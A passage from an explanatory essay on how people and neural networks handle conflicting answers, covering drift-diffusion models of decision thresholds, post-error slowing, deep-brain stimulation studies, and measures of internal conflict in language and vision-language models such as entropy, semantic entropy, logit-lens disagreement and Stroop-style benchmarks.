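where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and s dW is random noise of strength s. The person gives the right answer if x reaches the threshold a, and the wrong answer if it reaches −a first. Two formulas follow:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(y) is e to the power of y, and tanh(y) rises from 0 towards 1 as y increases from 0. The decision time excludes the time a person needs to see the display and press a key. The table gives results for s = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

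| Drift | Errors, threshold 1 | Errors, threshold 2 | Time, threshold 1 | Time, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 27% | 0.98 | 3.70 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.25 | 62% | 73% | 0.98 | 3.70 |

With a drift of 1, doubling the threshold removes most of the errors and makes decisions take about two and a half times as long. With a drift of 0.25, decisions take almost four times as long, and the person is still wrong on more than a quarter of trials. With no drift, she takes four times as long and is still right only half the time.

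In the last row, the evidence favours the wrong answer on average. At a threshold of 1, x still reaches the right answer on 38 per cent of trials, but only because of noise. A higher threshold makes right answers rarer because it gives the noise more time to average out. This could happen with the bat-and-ball problem if every attempt to reconsider only brought 10 cents back to mind. The person would also misjudge her own accuracy. If she assumed that evidence of this strength pointed to the right answer, she would expect to be right 73 per cent of the time at the higher threshold, but she would actually be wrong that often. Wald's test would not prevent this, because it requires her to know how likely each observation is under each answer.

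Some evidence suggests that brains do something like this. Shadlen and Newsome recorded neurons in monkeys that chose between two targets by looking at one. Bogacz and colleagues recount that activity rose in the neurons for both targets, but faster on average in those for the correct one, and that the moment when their firing reached a fixed rate predicted the response.

The formulas also show the advantage of letting the stopping time depend on the evidence. Suppose an experimenter makes everyone answer after a fixed time T, with the answer decided by whether x is above or below 0. The error rate is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −v√T/s. With a drift of 1, T must be 1.39 to bring the error rate down to 12 per cent. A person who can stop as soon as x reaches 1 or −1 has the same error rate after an average time of 0.76, because she spends little time on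 trials where the evidence is clear early.

### Slowing down after a mistake

Rabbitt (1966) and Laming (1968) found that people respond more slowly after an error, and Botvinick and colleagues cite both for the claim that accuracy also rises. In the drift-diffusion model, the slowing could come from a higher threshold, which is the natural explanation, or from a lower drift. Someone with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1 takes 0.76 time units to decide. If her threshold doubles, she takes 1.93 and makes fewer errors. If her drift instead falls to 0.25, she takes 0.98 and makes three times as many errors as before. Slowing alone therefore can't distinguish greater caution from worse processing, and settling the dispute requires measuring whether accuracy rises or falls after an error.

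When people slow down after an error, their accuracy often fails to improve. Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes* that it can even decline. One explanation is that any unexpected outcome distracts people. *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment* describes experiments by Notebaert and others in which the task was so hard that people usually made errors. They then slowed down after correct responses, which were now rare, and caution about mistakes does not explain that slowing.

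The question is hard to settle if people choose when to respond, so Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, fixed the response time. People saw one of four symbols and had to press the matching key about two seconds after the trial began, within a tenth of a second either way. The symbol appeared at a random moment during those two seconds, so processing time varied but people could not extend it. In the first experiment, with 46 participants, a previous error made no clear difference to accuracy when people had less than half a second to process the symbol. When they had more than a second, they were less accurate after an error than after a correct response.

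Adkins and colleagues fitted a model that separates how long people take to prepare a response from how reliably they then produce the right one. After an error, preparation was no slower, but reliability fell from 0.97 to 0.96 in the first experiment and from 0.96 to 0.91 in another where the next trial began immediately. The additional mistakes tended to repeat the previous one. Adkins and colleagues suggest that people who are free to slow down may do so to compensate for this impairment.

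Such comparisons have to account for mistakes clustering in periods of poor attention, which would lower accuracy after errors even if the errors had no effect. The drop in accuracy is also small when there is a pause between trials. But the experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply become more careful after a mistake. A person can notice an error, take longer over the next response and still be no more accurate.

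### Raising the threshold during a decision

In the rule that Botvinick and colleagues simulated, conflict on one trial changes control only on the next. Some of the best evidence that conflict can slow a decision still under way comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons treat some of them by implanting electrodes that stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to hold back movements. Researchers can switch the stimulation on and off and compare how the same patients make decisions with and without it.

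*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) used a task in which people first learn by trial and error which symbol in a pair to choose. In one pair, one symbol is correct 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The other two pairs are split 70/30 and 60/40. People then choose between symbols from different pairs. Choosing between the 80 and 30 per cent symbols is easy, but the 80 and 70 per cent symbols conflict because both are attractive. People normally take longer over such close choices, but the patients sped up when stimulation was on. Dopamine medication did not affect this, although it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes, so stimulation did not simply disrupt everything the task required.

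Faster responses could come from a lower threshold or from some other change. In *Subthalamic nucleus stimulation reverses mediofrontal influence over decision threshold*, Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues (2011) recorded from the scalp during a similar task and fitted a drift-diffusion model to the choices. They measured theta waves, rhythms of about 4 to 8 cycles per second, over the medial frontal cortex. Without stimulation, the threshold was higher on high-conflict trials with stronger theta activity. With stimulation, this relationship reversed. The result fits a pathway in which the frontal cortex detects the conflict and the subthalamic nucleus delays the response, though the theta activity is only a correlate.

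Recordings from inside the nucleus support part of this account. *Neural Correlates of Decision Thresholds in the Human Subthalamic Nucleus* (Herz, Zavala and colleagues, 2016) found that slow rhythms there, before a person responded, predicted changes in the threshold from trial to trial. The relationship depended on how cautious people were, so the same activity does not always indicate that a person will wait longer.

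*Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Herz, Little and colleagues, 2018) varied the timing of the stimulation within a decision. Patients normally took longer on difficult trials of a perceptual task. Stimulation reduced this slowing only if it came within a limited window during deliberation. That is good evidence that the nucleus helps to set the threshold during the decision. It is weaker evidence about conflict, because a perceptual judgment can be difficult when the sensory evidence is faint, even if two answers aren't both strongly active. All the stimulation results also come from patients whose disease affects this part of the brain.

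### How accuracy changes from moment to moment

The formulas assume that the drift stays the same throughout a decision. In Stroop and flanker tasks it apparently changes, which researchers can see by making people answer before they are ready. *The forced-response method* (Lee, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) did this with a flanker task that 126 people completed online. Two rectangles filled up in steps, and people had to press a key at the moment they were full, two seconds into the trial. The five arrows appeared at an unpredictable point during the last second, so the experimenters controlled how much time people had to process them.

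When people had less than about 200 milliseconds to look at the arrows, they guessed and were right half the time. With more time, accuracy rose steadily on congruent trials but at first fell on incongruent ones. Between 236 and 415 milliseconds, accuracy on incongruent trials was below 50 per cent, worse than guessing, with the lowest point at 367. The gap between congruent and incongruent trials peaked at 45 percentage points at 391 milliseconds. Accuracy on incongruent trials then recovered, but at 750 milliseconds it was still only 91.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent on congruent trials. Lee and colleagues think the remaining gap would shrink if people had more time.

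Ordinary experiments mostly miss the dip because people rarely choose to answer that early. When the same participants could choose when to respond, only about 2 per cent of their responses on incongruent trials came before 391 milliseconds. But *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks* (Stins, Polderman and colleagues, 2008) found these early errors by sorting responses by speed. In a flanker task, accuracy was below chance for responses faster than 400 milliseconds.

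The dip also appears with other kinds of conflict. In *Urgency forces stimulus-driven action by overcoming cognitive control*, Poth (2021) showed people an arrow on the left or right of the screen and asked which way it pointed. When the arrow's direction conflicted with its side, accuracy fell below chance at around 250 milliseconds, and people needed about 80 milliseconds longer to reach near-perfect performance than when the two matched. In a flanker task, the delay was about 120 milliseconds. *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* (Krause and Poth, 2025) found the same dip in three more tasks, including one where people compared numbers whose printed size conflicted with their value.

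Poth suggests that salient information, such as where an arrow is or what most of the arrows show, reaches the brain's plans for movement before information about the goal does. In the drift-diffusion model, this means the drift is negative at first and then turns positive, so extra time is harmful until the drift changes sign and useful afterward. Raising the threshold when two answers conflict makes sense in these tasks because the better information arrives later. There is less reason to wait in the bat-and-ball problem, where people who answer 10 cents may not come up with a better answer if they take longer.

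The curves may not describe ordinary decisions exactly. Poth and Krause (2025), in *The forced-response method: Urgency rediscovered*, point out that time pressure could put people in a special state of alertness, with both movements prepared before the target appears. Poth's participants had wider pupils, a sign of arousal, when the target appeared later and left less time to respond. The urgency that reveals the dip may therefore also deepen it.

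### When more thinking is worth its cost

A threshold is a stopping rule, but the formulas do not say where to put it. One way to choose is to give errors and time a common price. Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber (2002), in *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, propose that people respond at the moment when the sum of the two expected costs is lowest. The person doesn't know the right answer, so their model estimates the chance of an error from the probabilities it currently gives to each response. If there are two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, and each unit of time costs κ, the expected cost of responding at time t is

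2p(1 − p) + κt

The first term is 0.5 when the responses are equally likely, 0.18 when one has a probability of 0.9, and 0.02 at 0.99. Mozer and colleagues tested the rule on data from people who pressed one key for the letter X and another for any other letter. X made up 17, 50 or 83 per cent of the series. People were slower and less accurate with the rarer response. The model reproduced this with two free parameters. It also predicted how performance varied with the sequence of recent trials, with correlations of 0.96 for reaction time and 0.95 for errors.

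For two units with activations p and 1 − p, the first term is exactly twice the conflict energy, which helps explain why the same brain scans can fit both theories. Mozer and colleagues propose that the anterior cingulate represents the expected cost of a decision, but they acknowledge that the scans available to them were equally consistent with conflict detection.

The two theories differ in how they use the number. Under the cost rule, processing is worth continuing as long as the expected error falls by more than κ per unit of time. That depends on how quickly further processing will reduce the uncertainty, whereas high conflict only means that there is a lot of uncertainty to reduce.

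The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general version of this rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is the expected value of the action one would choose after it, minus the expected value of the action one would choose now, minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change the choice is therefore worth nothing, however informative it is.

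Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points and a system assigns its two candidate answers probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. Answering now would earn 55 points on average. An independent check that identifies the right answer 90 per cent of the time would raise this to 90, so the system should run it if the penalty for the extra computation is less than 35 points. A check that only goes over the same evidence and is still right 55 per cent of the time would add nothing, although the conflict is just as strong. Now suppose the leading answer has a probability of 95 per cent. The 90 per cent check is now useless, because the leading answer would still be more likely even if the check disagreed. A check that is right 99 per cent of the time would still add 4 points. If a right answer were worth 10,000 points, that check would add 400, and the system should probably run it despite the low conflict.

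Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) brought similar reasoning to the anterior cingulate in *The Expected Value of Control*. Two of the three had helped to develop the conflict-monitoring theory. In the newer theory, people choose among possible control signals by estimating

expected value of control = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of control

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and the probabilities depend on the signal and the situation. A signal has an intensity, but also an identity, such as attending to the ink or attending to the word. This fills a gap in the older theory, in which the level of conflict did not indicate what kind of control would help. Conflict is still useful as one source of information about the situation.

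A change in the reward or the effort required can reverse the decision even when the conflict stays the same. Suppose that concentrating harder on the ink would raise a person's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent, and that she would give up 1 point to avoid the effort. If a right answer earns 10 points, concentrating is worth 8.5 points on average after subtracting 1 for the effort, and not concentrating is worth 8. If a right answer earns 5 points, the figures are 3.75 and 4, so she does better not to concentrate. The theory is hard to test because nobody directly observes how much people want to avoid effort. A researcher who infers this from how hard they try can make the formula fit a wide range of behaviour.

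When two answers are more closely matched, that can be a reason to spend less time deciding between them. Bogacz and colleagues prove that for a given task, one threshold yields the most correct answers per unit of time. Suppose a person does many trials in a row, and each takes 2 units of time on top of the decision. With a drift of 1, she gets 0.25 correct answers per unit of time if she guesses immediately. A threshold of about 0.7 raises this to 0.33, but a threshold of 2 brings it back down to 0.25 because the added delay cancels out the gain in accuracy. With a drift of only 0.25, her best threshold is about 0.25. She is then wrong 47 per cent of the time, but waiting for stronger evidence would give her fewer correct answers per unit of time. Students do the same on a timed test when they guess at the hardest question and move on. If a mistake carried a heavy penalty beyond the missed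 point, the best threshold would be higher in both cases.

She may not know the drift in advance, but she can infer something about it from the time she has already spent. With a threshold of 2, a question with a drift of 1 takes 1.93 on average and one with perfectly balanced evidence takes 4. If both kinds of question are common and she is still undecided after 4, the balanced kind has become more likely, and it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence. People seem to lower their threshold during some decisions. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* (2018), Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues report that stimulation did not change this decline in a task without conflict, time pressure or reward. The brain may therefore be able to lower its threshold without the subthalamic nucleus, even if it needs that nucleus to wait longer when two answers conflict.

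## What counts as conflict inside a neural network

Botvinick and colleagues could calculate conflict because they had designed their networks and knew which unit stood for which response. A transformer has no such units. Its residual stream is perhaps several thousand numbers at each token, and none of them is labelled "red" or "blue".

The closest substitutes come from tools that split a model's activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something fairly specific. Hu used such a tool on a vision-language model and found one group of features that responded to red ink and another that responded to the word RED. The groups shared some features in both early and late layers. Hu does not report whether one group inhibits the other.

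Two distinct active features conflict only if they push the model towards different answers to the same question. To correctly describe a picture of the word "red" in blue ink, a model has to represent both the word and the ink colour, and both representations are true. Similarly, a model can represent that a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia and that the capital is Canberra without contradicting itself.

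A network has representational conflict at a given layer and token when two or more representations active there would each lead it to a different answer, action or belief, and the task allows only one. Researchers can test whether a representation has this effect by removing it. If the model then becomes more likely to give the rival answer, the two representations were competing. If nothing changes, the removed representation may only have described the input.

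### Which answers, where, and how strongly

Before measuring conflict, a researcher has to decide which answers exclude each other. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls two facts incompatible if they cannot both be true in the given context, and defines the conflict between two sources as the set of all such pairs. Many datasets use "conflict" more loosely. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where one diagnosis names a syndrome and the other names the specific pathogen behind it, although both are correct. It also includes documents about different people or things with the same name.

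The layer matters because a representation of "red" at layer 10 and one of "blue" at layer 20 may never have been active together. It also affects whether researchers can detect a conflict. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reports that a contradiction between a document and the model's memory showed no sign in the early layers and was clearest at layers 13 and 14. The token matters too. Instructions to answer in English and in French conflict at the first word, while two different length limits conflict at the point where the model could stop.

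Strength is the hardest to measure because activations have no natural unit. Probabilities are easier to compare, but, as Berlyne recognised, they don't show whether two answers are both strong or both weak.

### What is easily mistaken for conflict

A model is unsure when its probabilities are spread over several answers, which can result from conflict or from ignorance. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other may leave a jury at 50 per cent, and so may one witness who saw nothing. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, distinguishes the two cases by letting a source give weight to sets of answers as well as to single ones. A source with no evidence puts all its weight on the full set. The conflict K between two sources is calculated by multiplying the weights they give to each pair of sets with no answer in common, then adding up the products. If one source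 puts 0.9 on Canberra, the other puts 0.9 on Sydney, and each leaves 0.1 on the full set, K is 0.81. If the second source has no evidence, K is 0. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which uses this theory to decide what information to seek, warns against turning conflict into ignorance when combining sources.

The question "What color is the word?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the ink or to the word's meaning, and knowing more about colours would not help a model decide which. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge. An ambiguous question can produce conflict if both readings are active, but a model may also adopt one reading without representing the other.

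A question can be difficult without having two plausible answers, as when a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers. An input can be anomalous without suggesting any answer, as when the words of a sentence are scrambled. Errors often involve no conflict either, since a model that learned a common misconception may repeat it without any competing representation.

### Conflict in the input and conflict in the processing

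Contradictory inputs are common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a search returned contradictory evidence for 25 per cent of open-domain questions, even when the question was unambiguous. Tang and colleagues call this "objective" conflict and distinguish it from "effective" conflict, in which the contradiction becomes active inside the model. They gave three vision-language models questions in which exactly two of three sources (the picture, the text and the model's memory) contradicted each other. Depending on the model, 78 to 90 per cent of the written chains of thought showed signs of effective conflict.

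Those figures measure internal conflict only indirectly. Tang and colleagues inferred it from the written reasoning, in which another language model marked the conflicting passages. Their method would miss a conflict that never affected the wording.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) shows how much such a method might miss. Every prompt contained a document that contradicted the model's memory, but only about a third of the responses mentioned a contradiction. The most common failure was "silent adoption", in which the model followed the document without acknowledging any conflict. We can't tell from such a response whether the remembered answer was ever active. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the contradiction much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so final answers are a particularly poor source of evidence about conflict.

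### Measures that use only the output

The simplest measure is next-token entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It takes no account of what the tokens mean, so it treats any two of them as rivals. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how "computer" and "PC" take probability from each other although either would be a correct answer.

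For longer texts, researchers often average the entropy over many tokens, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) do in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. Averaging can hide a conflict, because if the model is evenly split between two options at one token in a chain of 200 and certain at all the others, the average is 0.005 bits. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that mean entropy during the reasoning rose modestly, from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), when some of the examples in a prompt contradicted the rule that the model had to infer. These averages don't show whether the model became slightly less certain at many tokens or much less certain at a few.

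The margin is the probability of the leading answer minus that of the runner-up. It doesn't distinguish a tie between two answers at 50 per cent each from a tie among ten at 10 per cent each, since it is 0 in both cases. Synonyms also distort it, but *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that they cannot change which listed answer wins if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the margin.

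Semantic entropy removes the problem with synonyms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question ten times. Another language model then checks whether each answer implies the other, and answers that do so in both directions go into one cluster. The measure is the entropy over clusters,

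SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the estimated probability that an answer falls into cluster C. In tests with 30 combinations of models and tasks, a correct answer had a lower semantic entropy than an incorrect one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an entropy that ignores meaning.

Clustering can also separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster's digital service was launched. The model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, and the method treated it as unsure. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the clusters with a network of links between answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a link is weaker if only one of the two answers implies the other. The full date implies the year but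 not the reverse, so these two answers would count as partly alike. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) instead analyses how accurately semantic entropy can be estimated when the judgments about matching answers are unreliable.

For a one-word reply, semantic entropy is essentially next-token entropy with synonyms merged. Sampling adds more information when the model reasons first, because separate chains of reasoning can lead to different answers even if each chain makes one answer certain. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model that answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but gave D, A, B, D and C in five samples. This example is hard to interpret because the model answered directly, without reasoning first, and a token with an entropy that low should come up nearly every time. The entropy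 and the samples may come from different sampling settings.

None of the refinements shows why the answers vary. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein mutation and sometimes a wrong one. The model could have two strong memories, or it could be guessing between similar names. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments that use semantic entropy to measure conflict within a model's memory, but concludes that the field needs new measures for it.

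### Measures that use internal activity

The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as the model normally does only after the last layer. One can then ask whether the layers agree. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, compare each layer's probabilities p with the next layer's q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

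This divergence is 0 when the two layers give the same probabilities and 1 bit when they have no token in common. If both layers give "red" and "blue" 50 per cent each, the divergence is 0, even though the two answers are tied. If one layer gives "red" 100 per cent and the next gives "blue" 100 per cent, the divergence is 1 bit, even though the lens never shows both answers at the same layer. The measure therefore detects changes in prediction between layers, which may or may not come from conflict.

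Ying and colleagues found that disagreement in the middle layers rose with problem difficulty, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.66 on four problem sets. Disrupting the text of a solution while keeping the problem the same raised disagreement in the last layers. Three of the five models showed less disagreement on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, perhaps because they had seen more material like the harder set in training. The measure therefore responds to difficulty and anomaly, and possibly to familiarity.

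The layer at which a model settles on an answer may not even be a reliable sign of uncertainty. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) compared correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions in five models, using errors as a sign of uncertainty. The probability of the chosen answer jumped at about the same layers for both. Models tended to settle on incorrect answers slightly later, but the correlations were mostly below 0.3.

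In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) made a better-controlled comparison by planting the contradictions themselves. They trained one copy of a 48-layer model on biographies of invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first, for example by naming a different university. They trained another copy without the contradictory versions. The entropy of the predictions fell similarly in both copies through the middle layers. The copies diverged only at layer 40, where entropy rose in the first and kept falling in the second. In this experiment, entropy was a better sign of conflict than how far each layer's prediction differed from the final one, which revealed little. But using entropy required comparison with a matched model trained without the contradictions.

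*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens, and proposes a version with a trained correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that a token can rank first in the lens's output at layer 10 and disappear later, while information the model does use may never appear as a top token.

A probe avoids the vocabulary altogether. In its simplest form it calculates

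P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the internal vector and training sets the weights w and the constant b. What it measures depends on the examples. If the researcher labels inputs as contradictory or consistent, the probe learns whatever separates them, which could be a contradiction between documents that never became a choice between answers. It could also be unfamiliar wording.

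The last candidate applies the conflict energy described earlier to the activations of rival answers:

E = Σ aᵢ aⱼ cᵢⱼ

Each pair counts once, and cᵢⱼ replaces the weight between two units. It is 1 if the two answers are incompatible and 0 if they are not. The activations must not be probabilities, because ignorance would then look like greater conflict than a tie between two answers. Ten towns at 10 per cent each form 45 pairs and give 0.45, while two towns at 50 per cent each give only 0.25. With raw activations, ten weak candidates at 0.05 each give 0.11 and two strong ones at 0.9 each give 0.81.

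*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) comes close to this. It calculates conflict and ignorance separately, and measures conflict by multiplying the evidence for and against. Other quantities called "energy" are only loosely related. The one in *When Context Misleads* (2026) rises when a model's attention is spread over many words. In *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026) found that a transformer energy measure predicts how long people take to read a text. Energy is therefore a plausible measure of difficulty, but attention spread over many words does not imply incompatible answers.

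### Five test cases

In the first case, a model is about to name a piece of furniture and gives "sofa" and "couch" 50 per cent each. In the second, someone asks it for the birthplace of a person it never learned about. In the third, it reads a document that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, although it has learned that the capital is Canberra. In the fourth, two answers compete in the early layers, but one wins well before the output. In the fifth, the developer's instructions require an answer in English, but the user demands one in French. The entries in the table follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

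| | Synonyms | Unlearned fact | Document against memory | Early resolution | Opposed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there conflict? | No | Usually not | If both answers are active | Yes, in early layers | If both responses are active |
| Next-token entropy | 1 bit: false alarm | High: false alarm | High only near a tie | Low: miss | High at a few tokens at most |
| Margin | 0: false alarm | Small: false alarm | Small only near a tie | Large: miss | Small at a few tokens at most |
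| Semantic entropy | 0: correct | High: false alarm | High only if answers vary | Low: miss | Low if the meaning is the same: miss |
| Layer disagreement | Unclear | Unclear | High if the lead changes | High if the lead changes | High if the lead changes |
| Trained probe | Depends on training | May react to unfamiliarity | May react to the input alone | Works only at the right layer | Needs training on such cases |
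| Product of activations | 0: correct | Low: correct | High if both are active | High at the right layer | High if both are active |

The first column depends on treating synonyms as compatible. Either word answers the question, so further thought has nothing to correct. Botvinick and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts a choice among equally permissible responses as conflict, and a speaker can say only one of the two words at a time.

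An unlearned fact produces no conflict only if every candidate is weak. A model might strongly associate the person with two towns for irrelevant reasons, and the product would then be high, correctly reflecting a conflict.

The fourth case is hypothetical for early layers, but there is evidence of something similar in later layers. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) found that probes detect a contradiction between a document and the model's memory best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. This is consistent with a conflict that fades before the output, but the conflict could also continue while its signal becomes harder to read.

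Semantic entropy fails to detect conflict between opposed instructions when the possible responses have the same meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation imply each other, so they belong to one cluster, even if the model switches language from sample to sample. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for opposed instructions. It trains a small network to give finished responses a high "energy" if they follow the user against the developer's instructions. A response that obeys the developer belongs in the low-energy group, however close the competition between the instructions was. The measure therefore detects a broken instruction, which is a kind of error, rather than the conflict itself.

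### From a measurement to a claim about detection

High entropy, a small margin or high semantic entropy is evidence only that a model is unsure. Disagreement between layers is evidence only that the model's prediction changed from one layer to another. A probe can be evidence of conflict if its score also stays low on unlearned facts, hard problems and odd inputs that offer no rival answers. The product is the most direct evidence of conflict, provided the researcher has shown by intervention that each of the two representations causes its own answer.

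To show that the model itself has detected the conflict, researchers need to find another internal signal that rises and falls with the competition and is used in later processing. Changing this signal while leaving both answers unchanged should alter what the model reports or does next, such as whether it answers at once or checks the document again.

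## Evidence that models represent conflict

If two answers compete inside a model, it should sometimes give the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested 47 vision-language models on Stroop and flanker images and on more realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". The congruent and incongruent versions of each labelled object differed only in the text. They also made harder versions that add a second conflict to each image. They report a benchmark of 4,410 tasks, but their breakdown lists 4,410 realistic items plus 2,732 Stroop and flanker items.

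In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models a text version of the Stroop task, with a written colour label in place of the ink. They compared the results with published data from 521 people who had done the ordinary task.

| | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 vision-language models, standard tasks | 85.2% | 56.7% | 28.5 points |
| 47 vision-language models, harder tasks | 63.4% | 29.7% | 33.7 points |
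| 54 language models, Stroop task in text | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |
| People, ordinary Stroop task | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |

The language models answered with the distracting word on 37.6 per cent of incongruent trials, which accounts for about five in six of their errors, while people did so on 4.2 per cent. The comparison with people is loose because people did not take the text version and the models had no time limit. In the flanker task, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But among the 18 models that clearly beat chance on congruent displays, the effect was 32 points larger than in people.

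The wording of the instruction can affect accuracy as much as the conflict does. Teker and colleagues asked one model for the ink colour of incongruent words, and it was right 60 per cent of the time. When they told it to ignore the written word, accuracy fell to 31 per cent, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the word. Across all their prompts, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent.

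CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, chose the right ink colour for about 20 per cent of colour words printed in a conflicting colour, but for about 78 per cent of meaningless strings of scrambled letters in the same font and size. This control shows that the errors are largely due to the meaning of the words.

These errors still don't prove that two answers were active at once, since a model that registered only the word would make them too.

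### Model size and thinking time

Wang and colleagues argue that increasing computation resolves conflict. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, their smaller models were much less accurate on incongruent images than on congruent ones, while the larger models did about equally well on both. On the harder versions, small models performed at chance on both types of image, while larger models scored above chance on congruent images and below chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to the dip in human forced-response curves, treating a model's parameter count as analogous to a person's processing time.

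The forced-response experiments varied how much time the same people had, but models of different sizes are different networks, often with different training data. A larger model may do better on incongruent images because it identifies colours more accurately or interprets the instruction correctly. To show that extra computation resolves conflict, researchers would have to give it to a single model, for example as reasoning tokens, and find that performance improves more on incongruent items than on congruent ones.

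The results on the harder tasks also fit the claim badly, since the larger models did worse than the small ones on incongruent images. Wang and colleagues interpret the below-chance scores as a sign of real conflict, because they would expect a model relying on a shortcut to improve steadily with size. But the larger models may read well enough to follow the distractor consistently, which doesn't require a second active answer.

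Size seems to help in some cases. Hou and colleagues found that the Stroop effect in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters exceeded the human effect by only 4.3 points (interval −3.1 to 14.2). Across all 54 models, they found no reliable relationship between size and the effect.

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports large differences among commercial models too. It uses a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which the model sorts words into categories whose pairing either fits or contradicts a stereotype. Three models from 2025 show the range on the gender and career test. Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 points less likely to sort words correctly when the pairing contradicted the stereotype, while the difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.

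### Interference behind a correct answer

A model that makes no errors may still have had two answers active. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested for this by giving familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". According to the glossary the answer is "forest", but the usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". The interference is

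Δ = S(control) − S(conflict), where S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

In one model with 2 billion parameters, S averaged 16.64 over six control words and was 8.03 for "doctor", so Δ was 8.61. Even with "doctor", the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so checking only which answer it preferred would have missed the interference. The average Δ was positive in all 11 models in the study, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71.

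Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred "hospital" when the prompt contained no glossary. Stronger preferences went with greater interference, as one would expect if the old association were still competing. This held for three of the four kinds of redefinition, but not when a word was redefined as its opposite. The correlation is better evidence of conflict than a drop in accuracy, especially because "hospital" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to supply the rival answer from its own associations.

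To find out which internal states matter, Wang copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the redefined word, its new meaning, and the same word in the later question. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this restored 92 to 106 per cent of the lost advantage. Part of that result is unsurprising because the redefined word differs between the two prompts, so replacing its activation in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word.

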